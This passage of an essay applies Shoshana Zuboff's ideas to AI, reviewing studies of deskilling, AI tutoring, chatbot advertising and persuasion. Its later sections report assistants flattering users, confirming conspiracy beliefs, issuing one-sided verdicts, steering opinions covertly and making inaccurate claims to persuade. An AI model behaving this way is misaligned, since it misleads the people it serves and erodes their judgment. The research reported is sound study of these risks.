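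This is the longest study of the question, but it covers one center. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a favorable editorial, notes that developers of the AI system were on the research team. A 2026 letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, points out that doctors in the study found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the examinations without AI. The letter suggests that the AI draws doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. That would be a fault in how people work with the AI, not a loss of skill afterward. The difference might also mean that the two groups of patients were less alike than the matching implied, which would make the study's reassuring result less certain.

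There is little evidence that experienced doctors permanently lose the ability to find growths, but some evidence that they may search less well while AI is part of their routine. The doctors in Poland and Japan also did many examinations without AI, which kept them in practice. Nobody has published a comparable study of doctors who used AI for every patient over several years.

### Do learners fail to learn?

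The bank manager who complained to Zuboff in 1981 that new staff did not understand banking had no comparison group. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, reports a randomized experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. After a lesson, some classes practiced math problems with a chatbot that worked like ordinary ChatGPT, some used a version designed for tutoring, and a comparison group had only their books and notes. Every student then took an exam without help.

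Students who used the ordinary chatbot scored 48 percent higher than the comparison group during practice and 17 percent lower on the exam. Students who used the tutoring version scored 127 percent higher during practice and about the same on the exam. The ordinary chatbot therefore harmed learning, and the tutoring version avoided that harm but taught students no more than their notes did.

The tutoring version gave hints instead of answers, but it also had the correct solutions and teachers' advice on common mistakes, while the ordinary chatbot gave the right answer only about half the time. The experiment therefore cannot separate the benefit of hints from the benefit of accuracy. A current model would make far fewer errors in school math. The experiment took place at a single school, and because the exam came right after the practice, it cannot show how long the harm lasted.

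Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin ran a similar test with 52 working programmers for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), research done at the AI company Anthropic. The programmers completed coding tasks with a Python library that none of them knew, and a randomly chosen half had an AI assistant. On a quiz afterward, without the assistant, those who had used it averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. The programmers with the assistant had finished the tasks about two minutes faster on average, a difference that could have been due to chance.

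The sample is small and the quiz came right after the tasks, so some of the gap might have closed with further work. Still, both groups knew how to program and differed only in whether they had AI while learning something new. Zuboff's mill operators faced a similar change, but they also had to give up an old skill.

In a third experiment, students with earlier access to AI scored higher on homework but not on the exam. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) describes a university course in mathematical proof in which researchers gave 75 randomly chosen students access to AI support earlier than the other 78. While only the early group had access, its homework scores were 2.56 points higher, after adjusting for earlier homework. On the midterm exam, which everyone took without AI, the early group scored an estimated 2.47 points lower, though the confidence interval ran from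 5.60 points lower to 0.66 points higher. An instructor who looked only at homework would have thought the AI was helping students learn.

People can still learn when they use AI. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) pooled 14 earlier experiments and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). It also reports a new experiment in which one study session raised test scores by about one standard deviation, and access to AI increased that gain by roughly a quarter. Part of the extra gain faded later. Some of it may not have been learning, because the students with AI were also more likely to break the rules of the first test.

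AI can also match human tutors at some kinds of tutoring. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, an American graduate admissions exam, to a human tutor, an AI tutor or no tutor, and found equivalent gains with the human and AI tutors. Stanford SCALE's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* describes two randomized trials in which AI improved students' results in live, chat-based math tutoring. In one, a human tutor supervised the AI's replies.

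### When an AI tutor helps

The most encouraging school trial took place in Sierra Leone, where Google tested its Gemini model with 1,763 students in 48 math classes. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports that classes that used the AI for half their lessons over eight weeks gained 0.258 standard deviations more than classes that did not. That gain would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

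Teachers introduced the topic of the lesson, had students work with Gemini in pairs, led a discussion and summed up. Gemini was in a mode called Guided Learning. It used questions to lead students through the problem in 76 percent of its messages and gave solutions directly in only 2 percent. Students asked for answers in only 5 percent of conversations, perhaps because a partner and a teacher were there to see.

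The true effect could be anywhere from 0.027 to 0.488 standard deviations. Teachers in the comparison classes received the same training but kept teaching ordinary lessons, so some of the gain may have come from pair work and discussion. Students who were already good at math benefited most. Google was testing its own product, although it hired an outside firm to write and give the tests. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public record of experiments in economics, lists 1,637 students at the end and 1,423 in the balanced panel, about a fifth fewer than enrolled.

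In the Turkish experiment, the tutoring chatbot also guided students instead of giving them answers, but they did no better on the exam than classmates who had only their notes.

The two trials differed in too many ways for their results alone to show why only one found a gain. The students in Sierra Leone were younger and shared the AI with a partner, and qualified teachers are scarce there. An AI tutor may help more where good teaching is hard to find, or it may help more when a teacher builds the lesson around it.

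*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) gives some support to the second explanation. Instructors designed AI tools for problems in their own classes, including tools for guided practice outside class hours and role-play with imaginary stakeholders. Learning improved overall, but the trial was too small to show which designs worked. The researchers observed few classes for a second term, so they could say little about whether the improvement would continue.

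### Can people still check the machine?

Linda Winthrop, the data analyst of 1981, could catch her bank's errors because she knew the calculations. Researchers studying whether AI takes away this ability have mostly asked people about it instead of testing them. The best-known example is *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), in which Hank Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used AI at work at least weekly. The workers described 936 tasks they had done with it. They reported less critical thinking when they were more confident in the AI, and more when they were more confident in themselves.

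Lee told Communications of the ACM it was plausible that confidence in AI "could lead to lower perceived effort". People may also have trusted the AI most on easy tasks that needed little thought, and a survey taken at one time cannot separate these explanations. The workers also said that their effort had moved from finding information to verifying it, and from solving problems to fitting the AI's answers into their work. Verifying is also a skill, so someone who solves fewer problems may be getting more practice at it.

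Interviews with recruiters suggest that much of this checking never happens. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 people in the United States who used AI in hiring. Nearly all felt that they made the decisions. Yet one said she could "almost blindly" pass along applicants her AI screening tool approved. Another kept full transcripts of his interviews but said people very rarely looked at them, since hiring managers got the AI's summary.

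A director of recruitment described a mistake that resembles what Zuboff found among people who could not question a program's figures. His team had scored candidates on criteria that an AI had written. The seventh criterion did not belong, but nobody noticed until they were discussing the candidates and wondered whether they should have asked about it. The error was easy to see once someone looked, so the team may have lacked attention more than knowledge.

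Junior recruiters seemed to be in a harder position. One with a year's experience said she was trying to become more independent because she did not want to find herself unable to do her job without ChatGPT. Another used AI to write interview questions about technologies she had not studied, and said, "I'm just reading from a prompter." Surati and colleagues call this deskilling, but some of these recruiters may never have had the skill. A few recruiters also learned from the AI. One asked it to write spreadsheet formulas and explain why they failed, and could now write one kind of formula by herself.

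People can report fairly well on what they do at work, such as whether they check a summary before sending it on, but much less reliably on what they have learned. In the Turkish experiment, students who used the ordinary chatbot did worse on the exam but did not think they had learned less. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, access to AI raised test scores without changing how much students thought they knew. The recruiters' worries and their confidence might therefore each be too great or too small.

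Reliance on self-reports weakens much of the research. Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026) collected 584 empirical papers for *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*. Only 21 concerned AI, and those relied overwhelmingly on self-reports. The researchers deliberately looked for harm, so their collection cannot show how often AI helps. Singh and colleagues cite a survey in which about half of business leaders said they already saw deskilling, but these leaders were judging other people's skills, which may be even harder than judging one's own.

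A better test would measure how many known errors people catch in AI output before and after a long period of working with the system. Shen and Tamkin came closest, since part of their quiz asked programmers to find and explain faults in code. The programmers who had used AI fell furthest behind on these questions. Those who worked without it had run into more errors and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned. Reviewing AI-written code requires the same ability, so this is fairly direct evidence for Zuboff's third prediction, at least among people learning something new.

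### Whether the AI explains or does the work

In Shen and Tamkin's AI group, quiz scores varied with how people used the assistant. Those who had it write the code, or kept asking it to fix their errors, averaged under 40 percent. Those who wrote the code themselves and used it to explain ideas, or had it write code and then questioned it until they understood, averaged 65 percent or more, about the same as the programmers without AI. They all had the same assistant, so how they used it may explain the difference. But they chose their own approach, and only a few people took each one, so the more curious programmers might have scored higher whatever they did.

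The school experiments had similar results. Students did worse after practicing with a chatbot that simply gave answers, and better after lessons with one that mostly asked questions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that controlled experiments repeatedly find better performance with AI and flat or reduced skill without it, and that much depends on how people use the system.

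*AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports an experiment in which 334 university students prepared for an exam on which they could earn money. Some had only a textbook, some could use an AI tutor after first reading by themselves, and some could use it from the start. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations. Students who could use it from the start did better than those who had to wait, which goes against the common advice to think first and ask the AI later.

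This result fits the others if what people do with help matters more than when they get it. A student who asks the tutor to explain a difficult page still has to understand the explanation, and these students had a reason to try because they would take the exam alone. An employee whose manager counts finished tasks has less reason to work through an explanation. The same assistant could then teach a student but not an employee, and Zuboff would expect this kind of difference between institutions.

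Zuboff's term *automate* fits the findings on AI that does the work. The programmers who had AI write their code resemble the clerks she described in 1988, who finished more transactions and needed to know less about them. It is less certain that her term *informate* fits AI that explains the work.

The second half of the comparison is looser. An informating system adds information about the work, whereas the AI tutors that did well often withheld information. The tutoring chatbot in Turkey had the solutions but did not give them to students. The colonoscopy system gives the doctor new information by marking a possible growth on the screen, but it also takes over part of the search, which can leave the doctor with less practice.

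The studies fit her account of intellective skill better, since she thought people learned by acting on data and not just by seeing it. On that view, learning depends on which part of the task the person still has to do. A programmer who asks for an explanation and then writes the code is still practicing. So is a student who answers a tutor's questions, even though the student sees less information than someone who gets the full solution.

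Beginners at work may lose teaching from senior colleagues as well as practice. Matt Beane, who studies how people learn on the job, told Communications of the ACM that AI often helps senior programmers work faster and better, but can harm younger colleagues who benefit from working alongside them. A senior programmer who gives a routine task to an AI no longer has to explain it to anyone. None of the experiments described here would detect this effect, because they test learners individually or in classes and do not follow teams.

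### Years of use, recovery and whether the skill matters

Most of these studies lasted between an hour and a few months. The Japanese one lasted three years and found no decline, but its doctors regularly worked without AI. An office worker who lets AI write every report for ten years, or a programmer who begins a career by approving AI-written code, is in a different situation. Bainbridge's ironies of automation would be most serious for people like these, who almost never have to take over from the AI.

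Long studies are hard to do well. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* points out that AI companies have huge numbers of usage records, but that these are much better evidence of how people use existing skills than of how they acquire new ones. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but not for whole workforces. AI researchers have paid the question little attention. *Brainrot* reports that a keyword search of paper titles and abstracts at several leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025 found no work on deskilling.

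Nobody has shown how quickly people recover lost skills. Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after removing the AI, but they had found no loss to recover from. To show that the Polish drop was temporary, researchers would have to measure a decline in particular doctors, take the AI away and see the same doctors improve. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomized crossover trials, in which each doctor would work for one period with AI and another without it, in random order. Such a trial could also help separate the effect of the AI from that of a busy season or an unusual group of patients.

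Recovery would be different for the students and the junior recruiters, because an experienced doctor can go back to an old habit, while someone who never learned to read code has to learn it from the beginning. Shen and Tamkin did not test whether their programmers caught up later. The 17-point gap on the quiz might disappear after a week of ordinary work with the library, or it might grow if people who understand less ask the AI to do more.

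It is also unclear how much the lost skill would matter. The Polish doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, after the AI arrived as before (0.063 per examination compared with 0.062). The difference was in how often they found any adenoma. These numbers are too small to show that patients were no worse off, and a missed growth may take years to become a cancer. But if a hospital always has AI available, how well its doctors search alone matters less than how many cancers the doctors and the AI miss together.

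An exam without AI measures something useful only if students will later need to solve such problems by themselves, or need the method to learn something harder. Likewise, writing code by hand may lose much of its value for programmers as AI does more of it. Finding faults in code should stay valuable for longer, provided employers hold people responsible for what the AI produces. In Shen and Tamkin's study, AI users had fallen furthest behind in this skill.

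## AI assistants and self-direction: Zuboff's theory extended

The experiments on skill measured what people could do after the AI was taken away. Zuboff's own statements about AI concern her other claim, that companies take over the direction of people's lives. In *Shoshana Zuboff, philosopher* (Nagovitch, 2025), a December 2025 interview for the Spanish newspaper El País, she said that AI is surveillance capitalism continuing "with some new methodologies". She said it still rests on theft, and that governments should abolish the extraction of personal data because regulating it will not be enough.

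Zuboff hoped to make this case in a book in 2026, but it has not appeared. Blackwell's, a British bookseller, once listed an untitled book by her for September 24, 2026, and her publisher, Profile Books, later gave the date as March 18, 2027. In its description of the book, Profile promises a "zero-sum death match" between surveillance capitalism and democracy and does not mention AI. Judging how well her theory fits AI assistants, programs such as OpenAI's ChatGPT that answer questions and do tasks in conversation, requires checking each step of her 2019 argument. She argued that companies collect more data than the service needs, sell predictions made from it, and then earn more by influencing the people whose behavior they predict.

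### Conversations as raw material

Suppose the runner with the sore knee asks ChatGPT instead of Google. She explains that she has a race in May, can't afford a physiotherapist, and has relied on running to keep her going since her divorce. A search log would have held four or five words, but the conversation reveals her plans, budget and state of mind. She volunteers these details because a fuller question gets a better answer.

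None of this is behavioral surplus while the assistant is answering her, because the service needs it. Whether it becomes surplus depends on how the company uses the conversation afterward. Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford read the privacy policies of six large American developers in 2025 and found that all six used chats to train their models by default. Training on chats resembles Google's early use of search logs to improve its search engine, which Zuboff did not object to.

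Using the same conversation to choose ads does produce surplus. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's chats with its assistant to pick the posts and ads they see on Facebook and Instagram. In the company's example, someone who chats about hiking later sees ads for boots.

Zuboff's charge of theft is harder to apply to AI assistants. The clearest case of wrongful taking in AI concerns books. In June 2025 an American judge ruled that Anthropic could train its models on books it had bought but had no right to build a library from pirated copies, and the company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion. The writers may have a just complaint, but it differs from the one in Zuboff's 2019 book, which is about companies taking records of people's behavior. A novel doesn't record its readers' behavior, and a language model trained on novels predicts text, which nobody can use by itself to sell a runner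 a knee brace.

### Advertising beside the answers

OpenAI launched ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) explains that the company's system turns the conversation into search queries and numerical representations, then looks for matching ads. A language model also processes the chat and selects candidate ads. According to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026), this model infers what the user wants over several turns, and an auction follows. OpenAI says it considers both relevance and advertisers' bids when deciding which ad comes first.

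So the runner might see an ad for a knee brace below the advice about her knee. If she has left personalization on, her earlier chats and the assistant's memory of her can also affect which ad she sees. If not, the system still uses the current topic, her general location and her type of device, according to Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*. The brace maker learns only how many people saw or clicked on the ad.

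OpenAI says in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* that ads do not influence the answers and are always labeled. Users can avoid ads by paying for a plan without them or by accepting fewer daily messages on the free version. OpenAI adds in *Ads in ChatGPT* that it does not show ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to people under 18.

For people who do see ads, the first two links of Zuboff's argument hold. The company turns what these users say into predictions, which it uses to sell advertisers access to them. It is much less clear that assistants make their money this way. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion at the end of August. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports a rate of $3 billion by early December, but that figure extrapolates from the days around Cyber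 Monday, and the rate before the holidays was $2 billion. Mills's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) puts OpenAI's total revenue at about $50 billion a year, so ads brought in roughly 4 to 6 percent. Most of the rest came from subscriptions, business customers and developers, whereas Google and Facebook earned almost everything from ads when Zuboff was writing about them.

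The share could grow quickly. OpenAI had 20,000 advertisers in late August and more than 100,000 by October 21. But its total revenue hardly moved between late September and late November and fell short of projections, according to Wall Street Journal sources cited in Ammon News' *OpenAI's annualized revenue reportedly hovers at $50B*. Investors pushed Google toward behavioral surplus after the dot-com crash, and a disappointing year could push an AI company the same way. *Surveillance Capitalism Gets Personal* (Dans, 2026) suspects that the race to build personal assistants may be a way to rebuild finely targeted advertising. Anthropic, however, promised in February 2026 to keep its assistant, Claude, free of ads.

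Advertising also changes how much a company wants people to use its assistant. Heavy use by someone on a flat monthly fee raises the company's computing costs, so the company has some reason to be content with less use. With ads, each extra message gives the company another place to show one.

The third link, profit from shaping behavior, has the least evidence. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* tells advertisers that they can reach people "as they explore, compare and decide what to buy". That describes good timing, and the revenue figures show what advertisers were willing to pay for it. Neither shows how many people bought something they would not have bought anyway, and eBay's search ads show that ad spending can be a poor measure of the sales ads cause.

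Users can also recognize a labeled ad under an answer fairly easily, but an ad inside the answer would be harder to spot. Brian Jay Tang and colleagues had 179 people use chatbots, some of which included product placements in their replies. People struggled to notice the placements and preferred the replies that contained them. The study was small, and OpenAI says it does not use this design. But the design is a much closer example of covert steering than Pokémon Go is, and for now users depend heavily on OpenAI keeping its word.

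### Can a chatbot change people's minds?

The evidence on political persuasion is much better. The largest study, by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, appeared in *Science* in December 2025. In three experiments, nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, most of which had instructions to persuade them. The participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale. Talking with a model moved them 41 to 52 percent further than reading a short persuasive message written by the same model. The most persuasive setup the researchers could build moved opinion by about 16 points on average, and 26 among people who initially disagreed. When the researchers followed up on some of the conversations a month later, well over a third of the effect remained.

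These effects are large compared with a two-point shift from reordering a feed, but they give little support to Zuboff's explanation of how influence works. If she were right, giving a model more information about a person should have made it much more persuasive to that person. Personalizing the arguments added less than half a point on average. Training models to persuade and instructing them to pack in information added far more. The models persuaded people by making a large number of claims, and the settings that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. In the most persuasive setup, about 30 percent of the claims were inaccurate.

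Hause Lin and colleagues found something similar during real election campaigns, in a study *Nature* published the same week. Two months before the 2024 election, about 2,300 Americans talked with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward Trump. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters shifted by around 10 points. When the researchers stopped the model from using facts and evidence, it became much less persuasive.

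The participants in both studies had agreed to sit through a conversation. A voter at home can close the chat, and most people don't ask a chatbot to argue with them about an election. The participants also knew they were talking to a machine, and anyone who heard only praise for Harris could tell the chatbot was arguing for her. By Susser and his colleagues' definition, most of this is persuasion and not manipulation, although a listener cannot properly weigh a false reason.

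A smaller experiment comes closer to covert steering. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to suggest arguments for one side. These people wrote more in favor of that side, and a survey afterward found that their own opinions had shifted toward it. Most did not notice that the assistant was biased. Nobody had told them that the suggestions were meant to persuade, so they had no reason to resist. No company had paid for the bias, so this experiment, like Facebook's voting studies, demonstrates a method but does not show whether anyone sells it.

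### When people hand over their judgment

Much of what worries people about assistants involves no hidden persuader at all. A user asks the assistant what to do, and does it.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, analyzed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude and was done partly at Anthropic. The researchers had a model classify each conversation by whether it could lead the user to form false beliefs about reality, make value judgments that were not really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. Severe cases were rare. About 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs, 1 in 2,100 to distort value judgments, and 1 in 6,000 to distort actions. At a million conversations a day, the rate for beliefs would still mean about 770 severe cases daily. Rates were much higher when people talked about relationships and other personal matters.

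In some of these conversations, the assistant confirmed a user's belief in a conspiracy against them. In others, it declared that a partner was abusive after hearing only one side, or wrote an entire message to a loved one, which the user apparently sent word for word. Users often asked for these verdicts and scripts and accepted them without question. Some later regretted it, and one wrote that they should have listened to their intuition.

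The classifier judged potential from the text of a conversation, and the researchers could seldom see what a person did next. They also studied only one company's assistant, Claude, but it carried no ads, which makes the study useful for testing Zuboff's 2019 theory. Nobody was selling forecasts of what these users would do or planning where they would end up. The theory requires a company that gains from a particular outcome, so it does not explain why these users gave up their judgment.

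Commercial motives can also influence an assistant through user ratings. In Sharma's study, users rated the potentially disempowering conversations higher than others. In 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues reported experiments with about 1,600 people, some of whom discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. Those who had a flattering chatbot became surer that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trains its model on ratings may therefore teach it to flatter without intending to. OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT in April 2025 because it was too flattering, and said that relying on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down had probably made the problem worse.

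This fits Zuboff's idea of radical indifference rather well. A company that rewards whatever keeps people satisfied doesn't care whether the runner makes up with her former husband or never speaks to him again. It fits economies of action badly, because nobody needs her to choose either one. Zuboff's early work may be the better guide. Nobody manipulated the planners in her 1981 paper either. They stopped thinking about anything their computer model left out because it was convenient and they had too little reason to question it.

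Whether such users have lost autonomy depends on the person. A user who sends a scripted apology and would stand by every word has only delegated some writing. The loss is greater if the user feels afterward that another person spoke. Christman's test for manipulated desires distinguishes the two cases.

Developers can influence which of these happens. Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues built *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) to test whether assistants ask what a user means, leave important decisions to the user and encourage learning, among other things. The 20 models they tested gave low to moderate support for user agency, and different developers' models did well on different tests. Newer models have since replaced them, but the variation suggests that companies are making choices about this, as Zuboff would expect.

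### One answer instead of many sources

An assistant also affects judgment earlier, by selecting what a person reads. In *Situating Search* (2022), Chirag Shah and Emily Bender argued that people learn from comparing sources, including how to tell which ones to trust. A system that reads the sources for them and returns a single answer removes that chance to learn, even if the answer is right.

Many people stop at the answer an AI summary gives them. The Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a Google search page had an AI summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 8 percent of visits, compared with 15 percent when it had none. They clicked on a source inside the summary in 1 percent of visits. Google tends to show summaries for questions that a summary can answer, so part of the difference would exist without the summaries.

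Zuboff's division of learning applies most directly to AI when assistants summarize, since a few companies now decide how to condense the world's writing into a paragraph. This influence doesn't require data about the reader. An assistant can mislead two people with the same mistaken answer without having profiled either of them. Its influence comes from being the only place people look, like that of the dominant search engine in Doctorow's reply to Zuboff.

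### Doctorow and the reverse centaur

Doctorow returned to the subject in *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, published in June 2026. According to the book's description in *Cory Doctorow's new book on AI is out today!* (2026), a centaur is a person whom technology makes more productive, and a reverse centaur is a person whom a machine uses as its assistant. The publisher's summary, in Progressive Geographies' *Cory Doctorow, The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* (2026), mentions warehouse workers without bathroom breaks and a programmer who has to review impossible amounts of AI-written code. According to the summary, people should ask about a technology "who it's doing it for and who it's doing it to".

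In a late 2025 lecture on this theme, Doctorow gave the example of a hospital that could buy an AI to double-check its radiologists, who would then work more slowly and miss fewer tumors. He thinks investors are instead paying for the hospital to dismiss nine out of ten radiologists and keep the last one to approve the AI's readings and take the blame for its mistakes.

Investors matter so much to Doctorow's account because he thinks AI is a bubble. Jain (2026), in *Cory Doctorow Is Making Peace with AI*, says he is alert to "manic circular financing", in which, for instance, a chip company invests in an AI company that spends the money on its chips. He told Jacobin in *Is There Life After AI?* (2026) that AI appeals to finance because it lets money substitute for experts, who are scarce and have to be persuaded to take the job. He is not afraid of the technology itself. According to Larkin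 (2026), in *Digital life doesn't have to be this way*, he wants people to be angry about monopoly instead of terrified of AI, and Farah (2026), in *AI doomerism is misplaced*, reports his view that AI's dominance is not inevitable.

Zuboff could agree with that last point, which is her own objection to inevitabilism. The reverse centaur is also close to her early work, since the mill manager asked about the same thing in 1981.

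In the lecture, Doctorow said that AI can't do your job, but that a salesman can convince your boss that it can. That claim has aged quickly, since AI now writes most of Google's new code. His point about working arrangements still holds, because the engineer who has to approve all that code is in the radiologist's position whether the code is good or bad, and may find it harder to object if it is usually good.

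The AI bubble is a weaker objection to Zuboff than it seems. If investors lost faith in AI, the companies would still have their users' conversations and would need money more than before, as Google did in 2001.

### Assistants that work for the user

Others, including Seth Lazar and colleagues in *The Moral Case for Using Language Model Agents for Recommendation* (2024), think assistants could return some of the control that platforms took. They accept much of Zuboff's complaint about feeds, which track what people do and treat clicks as a sign of what they want. An assistant could instead ask people what they want. The runner might request news about her town and her sport, and nothing about diets after ten at night, and the assistant would go through the posts for her. Nobody would have to infer her preferences by spying on her, and she could change her instructions in a sentence.

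That would serve autonomy on either philosophical account, since she states her own purposes and depends less on the platform. But the assistant would have to act on her behalf. One that also sells ads has the same conflict of interest as the feed, and more information about her life. Platforms would also have to give the assistant access.

Some gains in autonomy need no new design. Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers, added an AI in 2023 that describes photographs. A blind person can now have a letter read out at midnight without asking anyone or letting a stranger see it. On the relational account, this clearly increases their autonomy. Zuboff's theory doesn't rule this out, but her description of AI as a continuation of surveillance capitalism leaves little room for it.

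Persuasion can also help people. Thomas Costello and colleagues asked about 2,200 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to discuss it with a model, which responded to each person's reasons with evidence against the theory. Their belief fell by about 20 percent on average and stayed lower for at least two months. These conversations persuaded people through facts, much as the political ones did. Anyone who objects to all influence by machines would also have to object to conversations like these.

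### Abolition or regulation

Zuboff has gradually moved toward abolition. In her 2019 article on collective action, she wrote that surveillance capitalism was open to democratic revision and "may even be outlawed". By 2022 she wanted to abolish the data collection itself. In her El País essay *They steal our data, they steal our democracy*, Zuboff (2026) compares the practice to child labor and slavery, which societies ended because the harm to people was unacceptable.

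Even so, she does not dismiss existing laws. In The Irish Times' *'Privacy has been extinguished. It is now a zombie'* (2023), she wanted the European Union's Digital Services Act and Digital Markets Act to be stepping stones. In the 2025 interview, she again praised Europe's efforts and urged it not to give in to pressure from President Trump. The pressure mattered because the European Commission had just proposed making it easier for companies to train AI on personal data. In her 2026 essay, she recalls that Ursula von der Leyen, shortly before becoming Commission president, presented her with an award in Berlin in 2019 and promised that in Europe the individual would be "first and foremost a citizen".

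The European laws each address part of the problem. The Digital Services Act bans platforms from using profiling to target ads at children and from using sensitive data, such as religion or health, to target ads at anyone. The Digital Markets Act requires the largest companies to get consent before they combine a person's data from different services. The AI Act bans manipulative techniques that distort people's behavior and are likely to cause significant harm, which is close to a ban on covert steering. These rules may have had some effect, since Meta excluded the European Union when it began using people's chats to choose ads. But they have not kept advertising out of assistants. OpenAI opened its ad-buying system to advertisers across Europe in August 2026.

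Zuboff would answer that all these rules leave the extraction in place and that companies will find a way around each one. A ban on using conversations for advertising would be easier to enforce than a rule against manipulation, because regulators would only need to know what the company did with the data. To prove manipulation, they have to show what a person would otherwise have done, which took researchers tens of thousands of volunteers.

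But someone would have to define what the ban covers. An assistant cannot answer the runner without using what she tells it, and she may want it to remember her knee next month. Zuboff plainly wants to end the practice of choosing ads based on her past chats. Choosing an ad based on the question she has just asked is closer to putting an ad for running shoes in a running magazine. The history of child labor suggests that these details matter a great deal. The American law of 1938 that largely ended it in factories was a regulation. It set minimum ages and limited hours, made exceptions for farms, and abolished child labor where it applied.

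A ban of this kind would also fail to address many of the problems that studies of assistants found. The persuasive models in Hackenburg's experiments needed almost no personal data, and a campaign could run one on its own computers. People would still ask assistants for verdicts on their marriages, and a company funded by subscriptions would still be tempted to give them the answers they liked. Rules about how companies train and test their models would do more to address these problems than rules about who owns the data.
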